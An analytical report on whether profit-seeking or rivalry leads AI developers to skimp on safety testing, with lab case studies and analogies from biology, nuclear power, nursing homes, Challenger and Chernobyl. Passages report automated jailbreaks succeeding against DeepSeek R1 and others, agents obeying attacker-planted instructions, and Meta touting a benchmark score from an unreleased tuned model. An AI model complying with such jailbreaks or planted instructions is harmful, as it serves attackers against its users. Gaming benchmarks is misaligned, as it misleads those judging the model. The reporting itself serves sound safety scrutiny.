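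If the department was right, Google wanted profit both before and after ChatGPT, and only its way of protecting that profit changed. A company that earns its money from search advertisements has little to gain from a chatbot that answers questions directly until a rival offers one. The pursuit of profit can therefore slow an incumbent down, a possibility missing from the usual argument that it causes haste. Google's caution may also have been sincere, and its commercial interests may only have made that caution easy to maintain.

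### After ChatGPT

A few weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis was still calling for regulation, international coordination and careful scaling, according to *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Urges Caution on AI*, a set of notes on an essay from that time. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. In April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to respond to OpenAI faster. The merger also ended the DeepMind founders' long campaign for autonomy.

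Google became more secretive in the same months. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff to delay sharing their research, according to Slashdot (2023), which summarises a Washington Post report. By 2025, DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). If American developers are only a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, a six-month embargo hides a discovery for about as long as the discovery gives DeepMind an advantage.

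Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Google's openness therefore contributed to some of its rival's success. One researcher could not imagine Google publishing the transformer papers now. Google has a commercial reason for secrecy, but a university laboratory might feel much the same if a rival used its idea to overtake it.

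Some of the papers DeepMind reportedly held back had more to do with reputation. According to Sherwood News, researchers said these included work in which Google's models performed worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Outsiders trying to judge the safety of either company's products would have wanted to read both kinds.

DeepMind may also have lost staff because of its secrecy. Analysts at Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work, told Fortune (2026) that the tighter rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. Of the staff who left in the twelve months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. But Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the design of their best models secret, so pay or a wish to join whichever lab was ahead probably explains many of these moves better.

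That summer DeepMind was working to public release dates. Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June, then missed that date and another in mid-July, according to Fortune (2026). Google was therefore not releasing whatever it had ready by the deadline, though Fortune attributes the delays to stalled models rather than extra safety work. In August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive but stayed with the company, and Google disbanded the AlphaFold team in the same reshuffle, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (Bonk, 2026).

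### Before and after

| | OpenAI before | OpenAI after | DeepMind before | DeepMind after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release speed | GPT-2 in stages over nine months | One week for GPT-4o's new tests of catastrophic risks | Chatbot described but kept inside | Public previews, announced dates |
| Openness | Published most research, and eventually all of GPT-2 | Design of main models secret | Among the most-cited AI publishers in the world | Six-month embargo on some papers |
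| Safety staffing | One of three areas in a staff of about 100 | Many AGI safety researchers left in 2024 | Ethics board, later mostly Google executives | No clear change on record |
| Ambition to be first | Charter required it to stay at the frontier | Unchanged | Public contests in Go and protein science | Unchanged; the contest is now over products |

The evidence on safety staffing is the thinnest. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected his colleagues had left OpenAI because they shared his view that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. Resignations also don't show how many replacements the company hired. OpenAI's safety work certainly grew in absolute terms. In 2019 it had about 100 employees in total, and in 2024 it spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on one week of GPT-4o tests.

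DeepMind's owner was a listed company from 2014, yet for eight years the lab published freely and stayed out of the chatbot market. OpenAI took on investors in 2019, but it still finished releasing GPT-2 as planned and gave evaluators six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. The clearest changes at both labs came after ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot. If the owners' wish for profit had been enough to cause haste, both labs should have hurried sooner.

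The profit motive may plausibly have been there all along but not caused haste until a chatbot was worth billions. If so, haste requires a valuable product as well as an owner who wants money. Rivalry alone explains the timing less well, because OpenAI was trying to catch up with DeepMind from its first day and still took nine months to release GPT-2 in full. However, ChatGPT also gave OpenAI the public lead that Google's researchers had thought was theirs, so their pride was hurt in the same month that Google's search business came under threat.

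### Weaker models

The main flaw in the comparison is that the early models were much weaker, so developers gave up less by holding them back and ran less risk by rushing. GPT-2 could write fake news stories but could not break into a computer. OpenAI lost no sales by withholding it, and publishing it on the first day would probably have done little harm. By 2026 a delay of a few weeks could cost a developer billions of dollars, and a careless test could end in an attack on another company.

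As models became more dangerous, a developer that cared only about safety would have wanted more time to test them, but the rising cost of delay gave labs a reason to take less. At OpenAI, the cost of delay seems to have mattered more than the added danger between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although better tools and smaller steps between models may explain part of the reduction in testing time.

There is no clean test of how a lab with strong models behaves when it doesn't need money, because the computing power that made models strong also created the need for money. OpenAI never had a model as strong as GPT-4 while it relied on donations, so we don't know whether it would have kept its promise to step aside when that required a real sacrifice. DeepMind came closer in 2022, when it had a working chatbot and a parent company that could fund all its work. It didn't release the chatbot, but its parent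 also had a search business to protect, so the decision may have been partly commercial.

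## Developers with little revenue pressure today

OpenAI and DeepMind could operate without revenue only while their models were weak. A few developers now build strong models, or hope to, without depending on sales. If revenue pressure is the main reason developers cut corners, we would expect these developers to test at least as thoroughly as OpenAI and Anthropic and be more willing to postpone a launch.

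### Labs that barely try to earn

In early 2026 Russell Brandom of TechCrunch devised a five-level scale for how hard an AI company is trying to make money, regardless of how much it makes. Level five is for companies that already earn millions of dollars a day. Brandom put Safe Superintelligence (SSI) at level one, whose motto is "true wealth is when you love yourself", according to Futurism's *Major AI Companies Aren't Even Pretending to Make Money* (2026). He put Humans&, a start-up that had raised $480 million without saying what it would sell, at level three. He put Thinking Machines Lab at level four but thought it might belong at level two.

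The scale is one journalist's half-joking impression, and it measures plans for revenue, which are a poor guide to what the owners want. Investors who bought SSI's shares at a $32 billion valuation will make ten times their money only if the company reaches $320 billion. *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue and eager investors* (Clark, 2026) describes such labs as putting long-term research ahead of immediate profits, which leaves room for enormous profits later. A level-one lab can therefore help show how a developer behaves without revenue pressure, but not without a profit motive.

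### Safe Superintelligence

When SSI launched in June 2024, its founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". Hetzner (2024) noted in Fortune that they didn't explain how they would cover their costs or earn investors a return, or whether they would cap profits as OpenAI then did. In September, co-founder Daniel Gross told Reuters that they would spend a couple of years on research before bringing a product to market.

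Sutskever was less sure of the plan by November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. Asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence without releasing weaker systems first, he answered "Maybe". He still liked staying out of the market, because companies in it have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs. But he said he might change course if superintelligence proved far off, and he also saw a reason to do so in the benefit to the world of seeing powerful AI at work. Over the previous year he had come to think it more important to deploy AI gradually and in advance, since even people who work on it struggle to imagine what it will be like.

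Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. If AI is similar, a lab that stays out of the market also misses some of the evidence it needs to make its system safe. Sutskever replied that even a lab going straight to superintelligence would release it gradually.

His reasons for releasing earlier are close to those OpenAI gives for releasing models often, and an earlier release would also suit investors who want a product. But he held these views when SSI had raised $3 billion and had no sales to protect. When asked how SSI would make money, he said it was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

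SSI felt competitive pressure even without customers. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about why people learn from so few examples, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". A lab concerned only with safety might have published his ideas, but it might also have withheld them for fear that careless rivals would use them.

He also argued that SSI could keep up in research with far less money, because the larger companies use much of their computing to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 support this only weakly. Excluding what it used to serve customers, its computing still cost about $6 billion in those six months, three-quarters of what SSI has raised in its lifetime. Sutskever had said in the interview that SSI had enough computing to prove its ideas. Eight months later it took money from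 Nvidia to increase its computing tenfold. It also got access to Nvidia's new chips, according to the title of SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

Nvidia put in about $5 billion of the $8 billion total. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will probably pay the money back by buying Nvidia's processors. Nvidia would then gain from SSI's growth even if SSI never sold anything. That makes it an unusually patient investor but gives it no reason to want a slower race. The article also relays an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

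Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, an SSI investor, said on a podcast in early August 2026 that SSI planned to release its first model that month. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that on 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, said he had access to an unnamed model whose release would be the year's most important. Nobody had confirmed a launch when Globes published its article the next day, and Singh's account of the new labs that October mentions a product from Thinking Machines but none from SSI.

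The rush of hints may reflect pressure from investors, but there are two other possible explanations. Gross had spoken of "a couple of years" in September 2024, so a model in the late summer of 2026 would have been on schedule. Sutskever had also changed his mind about secrecy.

SSI published no research in its first two years, 机器之心 reports, and its website held little more than a mission statement and an invitation to apply for jobs. It therefore published no safety testing. It may be doing excellent work in private, but outsiders have only its word that safety "always remains ahead".

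The model people expect from SSI would also be hard to test in the usual way. Existing models stop learning when their training ends. Globes' experts believe that SSI has found a way for a model to keep updating its weights as it reads, but they are not at all certain that it has made a safer one. Sutskever had told Patel that he imagined deploying something like a very able 15-year-old who would then learn on the job. Tests before release would not cover what the model learned afterward, so outsiders could learn less from the length of the testing window than they can for GPT-5 or Claude.

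### DeepSeek before and after outside money

DeepSeek is a better case because it had no outside shareholders for about three years and released strong models during that time. The Straits Times reports that Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer had bought some 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls made them hard to get.

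In July 2024 Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek aimed to reach the frontier of technology, not to make a quick fortune. He had no plans to raise money, and said his problem had never been money but the ban on exports of advanced chips to China. He wanted China to contribute inventions instead of only applying other countries'. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights because, in his view, keeping a technology closed gives only a temporary lead, while publishing it earns respect and attracts talented staff. These motives of prestige and national pride could also drive a university.

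DeepSeek has faced little revenue pressure but has released models at roughly the pace of its commercial rivals. Between December 2024 and December 2025, it released its V3 model, the reasoning model R1 and at least four updates. The Information reported in June 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed R1's successor because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's performance. There is no comparable report of DeepSeek delaying a model for safety reasons.

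Safety work before release matters more for a developer that publishes weights, because it cannot recall them. Yet the report that accompanied DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 contained no safety evaluation. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania then used automated jailbreaks to test R1 with 50 harmful requests, and it refused none of them. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview, 86% against its GPT-4o and 96% against Meta's Llama 3.1. A commercial developer's model could therefore do nearly as badly as DeepSeek's, and the model from Meta, which also published its weights and didn't need the revenue, did worse than GPT-4o.

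The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker to divert them from their task. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so it had a reason to pick tests on which DeepSeek would look bad. That could account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

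DeepSeek did eventually publish safety results. Its peer-reviewed R1 paper, which Nature printed that same month, compared R1's safety with that of other models. The reviewers, who had no financial stake in R1, got DeepSeek to disclose more than its owner had required, but the disclosure came eight months after the model became available to download.

Liang's independence from investors ended in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised its first outside funding round. He supplied about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) of it himself, according to 第一财经's *梁文锋出资约200亿冲上热搜* (2026), which called him a technical idealist who now faced the test of commercialisation. Jiang reports that Liang also led the round to keep control of the company. By November DeepSeek had raised roughly 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) more, and Liang's stake had fallen from 81.65% to 67.4%.

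Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists Tencent, which develops its own models, and venture capital firms such as IDG Capital among the new shareholders. Venture funds have to return money to their own backers within a set period, so they will want to sell their shares, and DeepSeek's possible 2027 listing would give them a chance to. Liang can outvote all the new shareholders. But he told 36Kr in 2024 that he didn't need their money, and the most likely reason he changed his mind is that staying near the frontier had come to cost more than a hedge fund could pay. OpenAI's founders came to the same conclusion in 2017. DeepSeek's first outside round was only a few months ago, which is too recent to compare its safety work before and after.

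### xAI and Meta

Meta and xAI can also draw on an owner's wealth from elsewhere. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* calls the AI work of Meta, Google and SpaceX "profit-insensitive initiatives". The label fits xAI, which is part of SpaceX, less well than it fits Meta. By April 2026 xAI had raised over $45 billion, was reportedly spending $1 billion a month and expected income of $2 billion for the year, according to Social Media Today's *The latest xAI updates highlight major development push*. Musk can fund losses for longer than most founders, but xAI had just increased some of its prices and added products to bring in more money.

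xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally publish with a major model. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called this "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Both worked for competitors, and OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, so it may have skipped the publication but not the tests. A short report followed about six weeks after the launch, with results on harmful requests, biological knowledge and dishonesty.

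The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an update that had briefly restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Musk's objection to what he saw as the political bias of other chatbots explains that instruction better than a wish for revenue does, because advertisers dislike such posts. His beliefs led xAI to weaken a safeguard that most profit-seeking companies would have kept.

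Meta is a clearer example of a developer with little revenue pressure, because its advertising income covers its AI spending several times over. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence was the bigger risk. He was describing competitive pressure. Because he controlled Meta's shareholder votes, no other shareholder could stop him from acting on it.

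Meta published less about safety as it fell behind. Its long 2024 paper on Llama 3 described trials in which people planned attacks with and without the model's help. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 had embarrassed Meta, with a much shorter document that named the risks Meta had examined but gave few results. Meta also promoted Llama 4 with a high score on a public chatbot ranking, which it had earned with an unreleased version tuned for conversation. Meta's need for AI revenue was no greater in 2025 than in 2024, so a loss of prestige explains these changes better than a need for sales. Llama 4's poor reception may also have led Meta to publish less about it, since companies have little desire to write at length about a disappointing product.

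In *AI #190* (October 2026), Mowshowitz raised a similar doubt about Meta's Muse Wonder. He wrote that its excellent benchmark results "were presented in a way that looked rather sus", though he had not yet examined the model. Google released Gemini 4 Argon the same week with what he called a "robust safety report". Google, like Meta, has advertising income to fall back on, so having a rich parent company does not always lead to thin documentation.

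Developers that can wait for revenue increase the pressure on those that can't. In China, DeepSeek's prices, which Liang said he set slightly above cost, started a price war in 2024 in which ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent cut theirs. Big Technology argues that with five to seven labs close to the top, partly because Google, Meta and SpaceX don't insist on a profit, the best models command lower prices. OpenAI and Anthropic have to earn back their computing costs at those prices. Big Technology suggests they might respond by keeping their best models for their own products. Outside customers would then be unable to examine those models.

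### Non-profit and public builders

Some organisations that build language models have neither revenue pressure nor owners who want a profit. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes its Olmo models together with their training data. BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers organised by Hugging Face, released the BLOOM model in 2022. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages.

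All three developers tested for harms that models as strong as theirs could cause. BigScience measured BLOOM's social bias in English and French and attached a licence that forbids various harmful uses. Ai2 has checked how often its models comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. The Apertus team ran standard tests for toxic, biased and harmful answers, and left out text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. None of these measures resembles OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests for help with biological weapons, but BLOOM could hardly have provided such help.

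These developers disclosed more about their models at launch than DeepSeek did about R1, which was much more capable. This is probably because of academic habits. University researchers expect to publish their methods and have colleagues check them, and Nature's reviewers held DeepSeek to the same standard.

Cost is the main reason none of the three is at the frontier. The French state gave BigScience computing worth about €3 million. Anthropic spent more than that every two hours in the first half of 2026. In 2025, Ai2 won one of the largest public grants for open models, $152 million over five years from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia. The whole grant would cover about three days of Anthropic's computing. BigScience's BLOOM was the same size as GPT-3 but arrived two years later.

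Their goals also give them less reason to race. The Swiss team wanted a model that a public institution could inspect and legally use, and didn't need it to outperform GPT-5. BigScience had a deadline because its computing grant was fixed, but it wasn't racing a competitor.

| Developer | Source of money | Stated aim | Releases | Published safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Investors; about $5 billion of $8 billion from Nvidia | Safe superintelligence | None confirmed by October 2026 | None |
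| DeepSeek | High-Flyer; outside investors since June 2026 | AGI and open research | Several a year, with weights | None with R1; added eight months later |
| xAI | SpaceX, investors and some sales | To understand the universe | Frequent | Grok 4's came six weeks late |
| Meta | Advertising | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Yearly main versions of Llama; Muse Wonder in October 2026 | Detailed for Llama 3, brief for Llama 4 |
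| Ai2, BigScience, Apertus | Donations and public grants | Open science and public use | Small models, or one large one | Bias, toxicity and harmful requests |

### How much the comparison can bear

Developers near the frontier without revenue pressure have not been visibly more careful than OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek, xAI and Meta published less about safety than either company in the same years, and SSI has published nothing. This is evidence against the idea that the need to sell is the main cause of thin safety work. It fits the market-discipline view a little better, since Anthropic's business customers ask for evidence that hobbyists using DeepSeek may never request. Revenue also pays for safety staff. In November 2026, Anthropic was moving about twice as many people to safety and security work as SSI had employed in total that August.

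Publication is an imperfect measure of testing, however, because a developer can test without reporting, as Hendrycks says xAI did, or report at length on tests that were too short. Nobody has disclosed a testing window for R1 or Llama 4 that would allow a direct comparison with o3.

The four companies also differ in ways other than their need for money. DeepSeek works under export controls that limit its chips, and under Chinese rules that require companies to check chatbots for forbidden political content before launch, which may take up effort that an American lab would put into other tests. xAI reflects the temperament of one man, Elon Musk. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they cared more than most about safety, so its thorough reports could come from their beliefs rather than from customer demand.

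All four developers have owners who would profit from success, so their conduct shows only how developers behave when their owners can afford to wait for a return. Publicly funded developers have no such owners, but their models are too weak to show whether they would hold back a dangerous model or race a rival to release it.

Selection effects make this gap hard to close. DeepSeek and SSI both started with enough money to ignore the market, and both sought billions more from investors when they wanted to compete. Mowshowitz reports that Nvidia is also set to buy Reflection, a start-up that set out to build open frontier models. The people most worried about AI often don't build frontier models. Singh describes Conjecture, which has studied ways to limit what AI systems can do, and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a non-profit looking for safety mechanisms that people can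 analyse before deployment. Studying only companies with strong models can't show how either organisation would behave if it had one.

A publicly funded laboratory with several billion dollars a year, a model as strong as Claude and nothing to sell would be a much better test of whether the profit motive drives racing and corner-cutting, but no government is known to have built one.

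## Rivalry, ownership and safety outside AI

AI lacks a comparison between similar organisations that differ mainly in rivalry or in ownership, but economists have come closer to one in other fields. Biologists race each other with little money at stake, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies selling in a competitive market, and private equity firms bought some nursing homes and left others alone. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl, both in 1986, are weaker evidence, but they happened inside state organisations with no shareholders.

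### Biologists racing for credit

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a protein's shape gets most of the credit, which brings grants and promotion. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether this competition lowers the quality of the work.

Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals require authors to deposit their protein structures. The archive scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. One of these scores, resolution, is like the sharpness of a photograph. Hill and Stein combined three of the scores into a single index so they could judge the quality of the work separately from how interesting the protein was.

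Competition was harder to measure because biologists respond to the fear of a rival, and no database records that fear. Hill and Stein counted a race when a second team had already deposited a near-identical protein by the time the first team's structure came out. This count leaves out rivals who gave up early, so Hill and Stein relied mainly on a protein's potential, which is how often they expected other scientists to cite its structure, given features such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it.

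Proteins near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were over 60% more likely to be in a race than proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Teams finished their work on the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

Promising proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also studied structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for everyone else, so being first mattered much less to them. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins' potential rose, but far less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute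 the difference between the two declines, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. This is more than half of the original gap, and they consider it a conservative estimate.

The archive's figures combine scientists at universities and companies, so some of the racing may have been commercial. But university laboratories have no owners to enrich, and they differ from structural genomics groups mainly in what their funders reward. A national AI laboratory whose funders judged it on beating China would have much the same incentives as they do.

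The structural genomics groups also finished more than a year sooner on average, mostly because they seldom wrote a paper, and their work was no worse. A short project is therefore not necessarily careless, so a short testing window at an AI developer is not enough on its own to show that the testing was careless.

In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those told a rival was very likely expected to take 11 months, compared with 17 for the other group, but they planned only 3.4% fewer checks before submitting, on an index covering six kinds of check. Scientists may not like to admit skipping checks, or they may do every check on the list but do it less well. If AI developers behave the same way, a published list of completed safety tests would be little help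 in judging how much a deadline had weakened the tests.

Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. An improved version took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer, by contrast, cannot recall a model whose weights it has published or undo an attack that its agents have carried out.

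Structural biologists once had an informal custom for preventing races. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it finish solving the structure without competing. The custom faded as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI had the same purpose, and it also disappeared as the field became crowded.

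### Reactors sold to private owners

Starting in the late 1990s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets. About half of the country's nuclear reactors passed from utilities, whose prices regulators set to cover their costs, to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at reactors that weren't. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected the whole industry. She found that safety improved at the sold reactors. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. Accidents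 are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Other economists found that the same reactors raised their output by about 10 percentage points, and according to NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, the gains were similar across reactors of different types and ages.

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor makes a great deal of money, but only while it is running. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 (an invented figure) above its running costs on each megawatt-hour. Each day offline would cost its owner $720,000, and a month about $22 million, before repairs. A utility with regulated prices could pass much of its costs on to customers, so it had less reason to prevent the faults that lead to a shutdown.

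Lei and Tsai (2019) disputed this result in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. They reworked the analysis after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and without 2008 and 2009 they could not distinguish it from zero. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The feared decline in safety did not appear in either analysis, even though the reactors were running harder. This suggests that private owners selling in a market did no visible harm to routine safety and may have improved it.

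Routine safety is a limited measure of the chance of a meltdown, which nobody can observe directly. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small incidents also run less risk of a large one, which is plausible but hard to check. She warns that owners' liability for a catastrophe is limited, so their own incentives would not be enough. Her explanation therefore depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant. It might also fail at a plant that was about to close, because the owner would have no future profits to protect.

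An AI developer valued at more than a trillion dollars has a lot of future profit to lose in a scandal. By Hausman's reasoning, it should be more careful than a start-up that will run out of money in six months unless its next model impresses investors.

### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers 12,400 American for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. It measures deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it among 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

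A simple comparison of each home before and after its sale, against trends elsewhere, showed a rise in the death rate of 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the usual rate. But the homes had started admitting healthier patients after the sale, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the fact that patients tend to choose a nursing home near where they live (the median distance was 4.8 miles). Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill a patient is, so location works somewhat like a lottery. Estimated this way, going to a private equity home raised the death rate by 11%, or roughly one extra death for every 60 patients on the study's figures.

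Drafts of the study gave different estimates. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients* put the increase in mortality at 10% and the number of deaths at 20,150, while a July 2021 version (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) put them at 13% and 28,000. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The method also can't rule out that the firms chose homes that differed from others in ways that changed over time.

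After a buyout, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care in nursing homes, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes increased the hours of registered nurses, who handle the more medical work, and seem to have kept up the quality of care for the sickest patients. Healthier patients suffered most, and the homes kept them longer, which brought in more money from Medicare. The owners evidently protected the care most closely tied to obvious medical need and cut care whose absence was easier to miss. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it tested thoroughly for faults that clients would notice and lightly for the rest.

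Patients could do little about the decline in quality. The government's star ratings of nursing homes fell after the buyouts, but earlier research had found that families hardly respond to these ratings. Public insurance provides about three-quarters of the average home's revenue, so patients mostly don't pay for their own care. Quality fell mainly at homes that depended more than most on Medicare.

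Every home in the study was already for-profit, so the study compares ordinary owners with owners under a stronger and more urgent profit incentive. It doesn't show that profit-seeking as such kills patients. Debt was part of the urgency. Interest payments more than tripled after the buyouts, and quality declined mainly in homes with larger financial liabilities. A home with heavy interest to pay has to find the money whatever its owner is like, and so does an AI company with large computing contracts.

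Other studies of nursing homes are less damning. Gupta and colleagues cite research on five chains in Ohio that found little sign of declining quality, though it didn't look at deaths. Another study found that private equity improved the availability of nurses where homes faced more competition and worsened it where they faced little. Competition for customers can therefore protect quality even under impatient owners. But nursing homes compete by being good enough to attract patients, while frontier AI developers compete largely by having the newest model.

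### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Cold stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The engineers wanted at least 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was far below that. NASA managers objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

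The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, blamed the decision to launch partly on pressure to fly more often. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was trying to reach 24 a year. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took them from one shuttle to use in another. NASA was straining to meet a schedule it had promised, and the commission found no evidence that anyone outside the agency had pushed for the launch that day.

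The information that could have stopped the launch already existed. The rings had shown heat damage on all four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer. On the eve of the launch, the engineers and managers compared only the flights that had suffered damage, which hid the link to temperature. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about Thiokol's original advice, and nobody had invited a safety specialist to the discussion. Thiokol's engineers also felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

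A large penalty does little to deter people who are sure they will never face it. The Challenger accident grounded NASA's shuttles for more than two and a half years, but the prospect of such a setback hadn't made managers careful, because they hardly believed an accident would happen. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

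There was some commercial pressure too. NASA was selling satellite launches in competition with Europe's Ariane rocket, and it needed a high flight rate to make the shuttle look economical. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. A government AI laboratory that bought its chips, data centres or models from private suppliers could put those suppliers under the same pressure to please a major customer.

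### Chernobyl

Three months later, on 26 April, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine during a safety test. The engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. Earlier attempts had failed. This time, the electricity controller in Kyiv asked the station to keep supplying power, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The reactor's power then fell too low. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to keep it running, and carried on with some safety systems switched off.

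In its report to the International Atomic Energy Agency that summer, the Soviet government said the staff had mainly wanted to finish the test quickly. In 1992, after more information had come out, the agency's safety advisers put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. When operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction before slowing it. Specialists had seen this effect at another Soviet plant in 1983, and a reactor near Leningrad had suffered a related accident in 1975. The designers had not corrected the fault, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand how dangerous it was. The advisers also found that the Soviet regulator lacked the independence to enforce its own rules.

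No shareholder stood to gain at Chernobyl. The state owned the reactor, set the production targets, employed the regulator and decided what its engineers could know. Secrecy probably did more harm than haste, since an unhurried test by people who didn't know about the reactor's fault could also have ended badly. AI companies also keep findings from one another, and a state laboratory in a military race might hide more.

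The Challenger and Chernobyl disasters show that ending private ownership is not enough to prevent corner-cutting. They don't show how often public bodies cut corners, because both cases are famous only because they went wrong.

### What separates the outcomes

| Case | Who paid for poor safety? | Who could see the problem? | Could an outsider stop the work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Mostly later teams, who redid the work | Anyone, after publication | No | Worse work where rivalry was strongest |
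| Deregulated reactors | The owner, for shutdowns; largely the public, for a meltdown | The regulator | Yes | Routine safety no worse, perhaps better |
| Private equity nursing homes | Patients | Anyone who read the ratings, but few did | Yes, but residents would have to move | More deaths |
| Challenger | The crew and NASA | Thiokol's engineers | No | Seven deaths |
| Chernobyl | Workers, residents and the state | A few specialists | Not in practice | The worst nuclear accident in history |

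Whether the owner was public or profit-seeking explains little here. Profit-seeking owners ran both the reactors with the good record and the nursing homes with the bad one, and public bodies launched Challenger and built Chernobyl.

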